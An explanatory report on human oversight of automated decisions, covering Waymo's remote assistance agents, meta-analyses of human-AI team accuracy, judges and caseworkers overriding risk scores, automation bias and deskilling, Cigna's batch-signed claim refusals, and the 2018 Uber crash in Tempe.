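The remote workers who assist driverless vehicles are a current example. In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what their remote workers do. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

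According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the software sends a request to a pool of agents when it encounters an ambiguous situation. The system assigns the request to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of task. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. For others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", and the software keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the agent answers. The agent then returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

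Waymo's agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and they do not watch the cars to spot trouble. The software can also reject or delay their suggestions. In a Waymo video, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. However, Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo says it has used this only in training. Tesla's staff have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

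Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though agents are not assigned fixed sets of cars. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would take roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where Waymo and outside firms supervise them. A separate US team handles collisions and contact with the police.

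Waymo did not disclose how often cars ask for help, how often the answer changes what a car does, or in which crashes an agent's advice played a part. It called these details confidential business information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their remote workers step in.

The report also questions the companies' assurance that their software will ignore bad advice. It cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent had given the car incorrect information. The incident shows that an agent who isn't driving the car can still contribute to a dangerous manoeuvre, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

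### When too many cars ask at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 made this work unusually visible. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., requests began arriving much faster than usual, the agents fell behind, and some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

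In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area that day. Some were due to ordinary congestion rather than traffic lights. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually. Waymo reported two cases in which police, firefighters or other emergency workers moved a car.

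The cars that waited could not proceed without an agent, which made the agents gates in Baum and Laux's sense. This was hard to notice on an ordinary day because agents usually answered promptly. Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is a small example of Gray and Suri's cycle. Engineers removed many repeated confirmations, and the task of recognising and marking a blackout took their place. The difference is that this new task needs doing only once per event.

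### Three jobs under one name

People use "human in the loop" for at least three jobs with very different amounts of power. Katzenbach and colleagues note that computer scientists use it for people who complete tasks that are hard for a computer and for people who supply training data. Lawmakers and the public often mean an overseer who can refuse a result.

| Job | Example | What happens without the person | What makes the work grow |
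|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | A shopper scans groceries | The task stalls, or the software guesses | More cases that the software cannot finish |
| Supplies training data | A worker outlines cyclists in street photos | Today's cases go ahead unchanged, but later versions learn less | New models and new kinds of case |
| Oversees, with power to refuse | A caseworker must sign each refusal of benefit | No refusal goes out | More decisions that need a signature |

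Data labelling, the second job, can involve drawing boxes around objects, transcribing speech or ranking a chatbot's answers. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) describes labellers as part of the human infrastructure that lets AI appear self-sufficient, and their work as low-paid and often precarious. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, reports that some of the people who helped train ChatGPT earned as little as $15 an hour without benefits. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. However much they contribute, these workers have no say over any answer the chatbot later gives.

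A dispute about Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, which let customers leave without stopping at a till, was about which of the first two jobs workers mainly did. Sims writes that the system relied on workers in India to monitor customers. Amazon has said its workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. If Amazon is right, the shops could have run for a while without most of those workers. But if the workers routinely worked out what customers had taken, they were acting as remote cashiers.

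Waymo's agents mostly do the first job. They may also do the second, if the company uses their answers to improve the software, as Aurora does with recordings of its remote sessions. They are not overseers in any strong sense, because they see only what the software sends them, and the power to refuse lies mainly with the software. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, comes closer to oversight. If a vehicle proposes a manoeuvre outside its usual limits, an agent can approve it, although the software still makes a final check.

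A company can truthfully say that humans support its system even if nobody there could stop a bad decision. It can also have many people working on the system and still be right that none of them is driving.

### Is the work temporary?

Many engineers expect these workers to become unnecessary as the software improves. The easiest way to test this is to measure whether human work per unit of output, such as hours per ride, falls over time.

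By Waymo's figures, remote assistance already takes far less labour than driving. Seventy agents on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The fleet provides about 400,000 rides in that week, or 34 for each hour of remote work. If rides last 20 minutes, human drivers would need about 133,000 hours for them, more than eleven times as much, even without counting the time between passengers. The popular suspicion that somebody abroad is secretly driving each car is inconsistent with these numbers.

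But a single week's figures cannot show a trend, and neither can comparisons with other fleets. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, repeats a *New York Times* report that the robotaxi company Cruise had 1.5 workers for every vehicle. Human Progress, a website that argues the world is improving, says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and later relaxed the rule. These ratios are not directly comparable with Waymo's, which looks far better. Cruise's figure counts workers, while Waymo's counts only agents on duty at a given moment, and the Chinese figure was a legal minimum, which may have exceeded what the cars needed.

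The most direct evidence is Waymo's statement that improvements have "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile. This is plausible, and the change after the blackout is an example of how it could happen. But Waymo published no numbers with the statement, so nobody outside the company can check how much the rate fell or whether it is still falling.

Even a steep fall in requests per mile need not mean fewer workers. If a fleet doubles its mileage while the number of requests per mile halves, it will send as many requests as before. Waymo is growing at roughly that pace. Its February letter gave safety results for its first 127 million driverless miles, and by late September Waymo (2026) was reporting on 270 million. People who say the work is disappearing and people who say it is permanent could both be right, since the first group may mean the work per ride and the second the whole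 workforce.

A company also has to staff for bad days like the blackout, as well as average ones. If cars rarely need help but all need it at once, the company can't use the low average rate to decide how many people to keep available. It can employ spare agents, accept that the service will sometimes stop, or redesign the software so that it no longer needs human help.

Remote agents do only part of the work. Waymo told Markey that they are a small share of the people who support its fleet, and that the company brings hundreds of jobs to each city it serves, for workers such as mechanics, electricians and depot staff. Better driving software will do little to reduce the work of cleaning the cars. A fair test would be to count everyone's hours per ride over several years, including those of the firefighter who wakes the passenger, but no robotaxi company has published such a count.

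## Do human reviewers improve automated decisions?

Human review makes automated decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In a yes-or-no decision, every override does one or the other, so more than half of the overrides must be right. This is hard to achieve when the software is accurate. If it gets 5% of cases wrong, a reviewer who overrides at random will be right only 5% of the time. To improve accuracy, she has to pick out cases that the software gets wrong more than half the time, which is more than ten times its usual error rate.

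The break-even calculation for the benefits office used invented rates for catching errors and overturning correct decisions. To find out what real reviewers achieve, researchers need to compare the accuracy of the software alone, people alone, and the two together. Many studies don't test the software alone. They can show that software helps people decide more accurately, but they can't tell an office whether paying for review would improve on the software's own decisions.

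### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 comparisons.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people would gain 6.4 points from working with AI (g = 0.64), but the pair would score 2.3 points below the better one alone (g = −0.23).

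The second average mixes two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The second result applies to an office whose software is already more accurate than its staff.

In one of the experiments, people did several classification tasks with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. Their results differed sharply between two of the tasks:

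| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews checked for fakes, the AI alone misjudged 27 and people with its advice misjudged 31, so they spoiled four more answers than they corrected. Out of 100 birds, the AI alone misidentified 27 and people with its advice misidentified 10. The AI made the same number of errors in both tasks, so the difference must come from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review will also struggle to notice when the AI has misjudged one.

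The results also differed between decision tasks and creative tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19), but that result comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person's choice was usually final. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task, which is too few to tell whether that helps.

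Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's advice and displaying its confidence, made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings may not apply to people on the loop rather than in it. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble the work of a benefits office. Comparing the combined system with the better of the person and the AI is also a strict test, because an office may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better.

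### Does newer AI change the result?

Most of the AI in those experiments was older and not generative. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI that updates automatically as new papers appear. Their preprint, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), reports results from 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

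Here too, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than one in ten, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can't be used to tell whether the person improved on the AI. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but was still statistically significant.

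This is weaker support than an independent replication because the researchers are the same and AI agents did nearly all the searching, selecting and extracting of figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had an AI model from a different company check samples, and its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on the full papers. They warn that models from different companies may still make similar mistakes.

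Unlike in the 2024 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its advice. People and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of the work. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Workers recruited through online task sites gained less from AI than other participants did, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments that rely on them.

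### Reviewers with the same facts as the software

Green and Chen ran one of the most detailed of those experiments in March 2019 for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 online workers to estimate how likely real defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. In a parallel experiment, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each participant read short profiles of 40 people and rated each person's risk from 0% to 100%.

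The score for each answer was 1 minus the square of the error. Someone who put the risk at 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant stayed out of trouble (1 − 0.3²) and 0.51 if he didn't (1 − 0.7²). The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who gave their own estimate first, then saw the model's and could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
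| People who saw the model's estimate and learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |

The model's estimate helped people in almost every arrangement, but no arrangement did as well as the model alone. People did best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the model's. The gain was small, but it is some evidence for a similar arrangement that Pääkkönen and colleagues later proposed for judges. Part of the gain came from practice, because seeing the model's estimates on earlier cases improved people's own first estimates on later ones.

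Learning the outcomes made people's predictions worse. A defendant either gets into trouble or doesn't, and after seeing the first result, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. This scoring rule penalizes a confident wrong answer far more than a cautious one.

Green and Chen also found that participants could not tell how accurate they or the model had been. When the model's estimate was higher than the one people typically gave unaided, participants moved halfway towards it if the defendant was Black, but only about an eighth of the way if he was white. Asking participants for their own estimate first removed most of that difference. A reviewer can therefore add racial bias to the results of a model that does not use race.

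The participants were weak forecasters. About 32% of the defendants in the sample got into trouble, so someone who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78. That is well above the score of people working alone and about the same as that of the best assisted group. A bail judge ought to do better, but the experiment can't show whether one would.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) more directly tested the power to override. The researchers showed 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, short profiles of American high-school students and asked how each high-school student had ranked in a national maths test. Participants chose whether to get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that were almost identical and told participants that the two sources were equally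 accurate. The recommendation became the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it.

Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its answers, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Across recommendations from both sources, adjustments slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants who could make adjustments were nevertheless more confident in their answers.

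The reviewers adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they were not just approving everything. But they adjusted the worst recommendations, those off by at least 26 percentiles, slightly less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts.

Choosing the model more often could not improve the answers in this experiment, because the model was no better than the human source. More frequent use could still help in an office where caseworkers would otherwise ignore a model that is better than they are. The right to override the model might persuade them to use it, and their decisions would then be more accurate than the ones they make alone, even if less accurate than the model's.

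In both experiments, people had essentially the same facts as the model, except that Green and Chen's participants also saw race and gender. No participant could find out about a broken leg or check a payslip. The experiments tested whether people weigh a fixed set of facts better than a formula does, which Meehl's studies had already given good reason to doubt. Neither experiment tested the main argument for review, which is that a person can know something the software doesn't.

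### Reviewers who could check the records

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that condenses public records about the family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The workers had more information than the tool. But if it put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

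A technical fault then corrupted some of the tool's inputs, often by returning zero where the records held another value. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

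The workers did use the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they followed it less when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low because of the fault, compared with about 30% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label, the displayed score made hardly any difference to whether they investigated, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

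The reviewers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that carried it.

Later visits to the families suggest the workers had been right about the underrated cases. Among cases in the same band of displayed scores, social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The decision to accept a case is also a human judgement, however, so it does not prove what would have happened to the child.

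De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers heard the original call and could look up the records. The fault affected the score but not the records, so workers could still find the correct information. They had also learned to do the job before the score was introduced. A caseworker who can open the payslips of the woman whose employer reported her wages twice is in much the same position.

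This explains much of the contrast with the experiment in Switzerland. There, a large error meant that a student had done much better or worse than her profile suggested, and nothing on the screen could have revealed it. In Allegheny County, the error was a malfunction that left evidence. People are more likely to catch a wrong input than to notice that a sound forecast will turn out wrong.

The study has no result for the tool alone, so it can't show that workers using the tool would do better than a properly working tool by itself. The faulty scores also weren't randomly assigned, though deliberately showing workers wrong scores in real abuse cases would be unethical. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can limit the damage from a fault, but it doesn't settle whether they should overrule a tool that works.

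### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Staff with extra information can also misuse it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into three groups by score, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Managers saw each applicant's group and could still hire whomever they liked, including someone from the middle group when someone from the highest group was available.

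People hired with the help of the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. But managers who appeared to overrule the test more often than others with similar applicant pools made worse hires on average. Managers could meet the applicants, so they may well have learned something useful beyond the test results. Still, Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they knew more.

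The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, so a manager who chose a better worker who was likely to leave sooner would look mistaken. The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, and a manager in a hurry may not wait for the best candidate. Still, these were real decisions by people who hire for a living, so participants' inexperience can't explain all the poor results of review in the laboratory.

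### Judges who overruled a risk score

The best evidence on professional reviewers comes from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Judges there see a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They also see information the algorithm does not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. They often override the recommendation.

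In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, since a judge may override the algorithm simply because she is stricter than its designers. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 would have done so had she released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, her choices led to three more cases of misconduct for the same number of releases.

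The selective labels problem arises here too, because some of the 80 people the algorithm would have released were in jail. As in the New York study, the court assigned cases almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could use similar people whom other judges had released to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override.

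The other 10% did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience, though the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

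The less skilled judges also reacted more strongly to alarming cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail other people whose recorded risk was low. This did not measurably reduce misconduct.

The study's main weakness is that its findings depend heavily on the estimates for jailed defendants. From the records alone, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, though several ways of making the estimates gave similar answers.

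By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which makes the comparison fairer here than in many other settings. A sentencing judge has to weigh other things too, and a caseworker might reasonably give up a little accuracy to hear someone out. Reviewers in these roles may lower measured accuracy and still do part of the job well.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

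### Doctors and newer models

In medicine, the relative skill of people and software is changing quickly. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could choose the right medical calculator, a formula doctors use for tasks such as estimating a patient's risk. On 100 multiple-choice questions, two human annotators averaged 79.5%, while the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66.0%.

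If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds, people who outscore a model by that much should be able to improve its answers. But the researchers did not test people and the model together, and newer models have replaced o1. If a hospital hired reviewers because of this comparison, its next model might be better than they are, and they might then make its answers worse.

The Swedish breast-screening trial is far stronger evidence that AI can help doctors. But it had no group with AI alone, so it can't show how many cancers or false alarms depended on the remaining radiologist.

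### When review helped

In these studies, reviewers helped most clearly when they were better at the task than the software, as with the pictures of birds. The Allegheny County workers were not necessarily better forecasters than a tool that was working properly, but they could check its inputs against the records. The skilled judges also seem to have had useful information that the algorithm lacked, and they knew which information to ignore. Their colleagues had the same opportunity and mostly made things worse, so giving reviewers more information is not enough.

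How an office organises the work seems to matter less. Asking people for their own judgement first improved their results in Green and Chen's experiment, but not enough to match the model. Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task looks promising in the 2026 meta-analysis, but still needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

Human review may stop improving an office's decisions, because the software may get better and the staff who learned the work without it will eventually leave. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether call workers hired after the tool arrived would catch its faults as well as those hired earlier. To check whether review still helps, an office could regularly sample cases and record the software's output, a reviewer's judgement before she sees that output, and her final decision. It could then compare all three with the result of a thorough investigation.

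An office could also let only its best reviewers override the software, but it would need many cases to identify them. A reviewer whose overrides are right half the time does not improve accuracy. She still has about a one in ten chance of getting at least 30 of 50 overrides (60%) right, so an office with twenty such reviewers should expect about two of them to look skilled. Over 200 overrides, her chance of getting at least 60% right falls to about 0.3%.

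## Why do human overseers miss errors?

A capable reviewer can get worse at catching errors once software does most of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who operate automated industrial plants and aircraft. Later researchers have studied several causes, and employers add others when they give reviewers too little time or power.

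### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge described a designer who sees the operator as slow and unreliable and tries to automate her job. The operator keeps the tasks that are too hard to automate. She also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Human overseers need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill if they no longer practise. They also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than they needed before. It is odd, too, to ask them to monitor the system, because the company installed it on the grounds that it does the job better than they do. If it uses more data than they can take in and decides faster than they can think, they can't check its steps and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

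Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators learn the least from routine work. An organisation that automated to save money is unlikely to want to pay for that training.

### Losing track of what is happening

Operators have situation awareness when they know what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who do a task by hand get much of this knowledge as they work, but those who only watch have to build it separately, sometimes during an emergency.

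*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where their main job was to monitor the automation.

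At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had no direct gauge for an important supply of cooling water. They inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They then shut off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Elish notes that air travel has become much safer as aircraft have become more automated, and these accidents don't mean that automation makes flying or power generation more dangerous overall. But when an automated system fails, the people in charge may poorly understand what it has been doing. The caseworker who sees only a low score for a housing claim is in a similar position. If she had worked out the claim herself, she would have had to check the wages and might have noticed that the same month appeared twice.

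### Trusting the machine over the evidence

Automation bias can affect people even when all the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

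| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to what they think is AI advice. It can't show how often doctors are misled by a real product, which should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

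Scepticism about AI may do little to protect overseers from its errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports an experiment in which physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and judged the drug more effective for those patients. The wrong classifications swayed most physicians, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability.

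The bias also seems stronger when an answer is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports this pattern and adds that explanations of the AI's reasoning sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists 10 that described over-reliance or related biases, but it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing the AI make an error. So if an office only tells its caseworkers to be more suspicious, they might catch more errors but also override more correct decisions.

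### When errors are rare

British radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a clock hand that occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. Within half an hour, people were missing noticeably more of the longer jumps. Bainbridge used this research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch closely for long when very little happens.

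Human overseers are more likely to miss an error when the software is reliable. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

Human overseers miss errors partly because they get bored, but also because most of their suspicions can be false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a caseworker notices something odd about every claim that the software gets wrong, and also about 2% of the claims it gets right. If the software gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong, she will stop to investigate 69 times and find 50 errors. If it gets only one claim in 1,000 wrong, she will stop about 21 times and find one error. Because nearly all her suspicions are then mistaken, she may reasonably start to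 ignore them and miss the real error.

### Losing the skill

Doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera, may have lost some skill after they began using AI. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

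That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate. The result is worrying because these were experienced doctors. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and other changes at the centres may have affected the doctors' work. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

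Doctors who work with AI seem to be losing the skill they need to notice what it has missed. A hospital might not mind this if the AI were always available and always right. Trainees who learn the job with AI from the first day may never acquire the skill at all.

### How employers produce nominal oversight

An alert and skilled reviewer will still miss errors if she has no time to look for them. Suppose a caseworker must sign 60 claims in a 450-minute working day. Skimming and signing a claim takes two minutes, while checking one properly takes 20. To sign them all on time, she can check only 18, or 30%, and must trust the software on the rest. If her manager doubles the quota to 120, she can check only 11, or 9%.

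Limited authority can also lead overseers to let errors through. If a claims reviewer can accept an automated score with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's consent to change it, she has a reason to accept it even when she has doubts. Her employer can still report that a person reviewed every claim.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme version of this at the American health insurer Cigna. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each test or procedure with a list of illnesses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. When the two did not match, the system sent the claim to one of the company's doctors to refuse. Former employees said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

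Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for those two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases.

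Cigna's PxDx system made more small claims worth refusing. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many of these claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

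Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims on the list. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

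There is no published figure for how often the list was wrong. If it was always right, a doctor's review would have added only cost, but in at least one case an independent reviewer disagreed with it. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and the independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary. Even if such cases were rare, the signatures gave patients the impression that a doctor had considered their claims, as laws in many states require.

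Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna's lawyers told the court that the ProPublica article was "misleading and inflammatory" and that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the algorithm. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed. He rejected a reading that would let the algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

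That ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether Cigna had broken the law. In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

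### The moral crumple zone

When a system with a human overseer fails, people often blame the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an overseer who is blamed despite having had limited control over the system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The overseer absorbs the blame for the accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

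Elish discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's software was driving, and a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the operator might face charges.

The NTSB's investigation found many problems with the software. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other objects. After each change it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms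 and give the operator time to act. After that, it was designed to brake at its maximum only if this could still prevent the crash.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference. It had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

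Vasquez had been streaming a video on her phone, though she denied using it while driving. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

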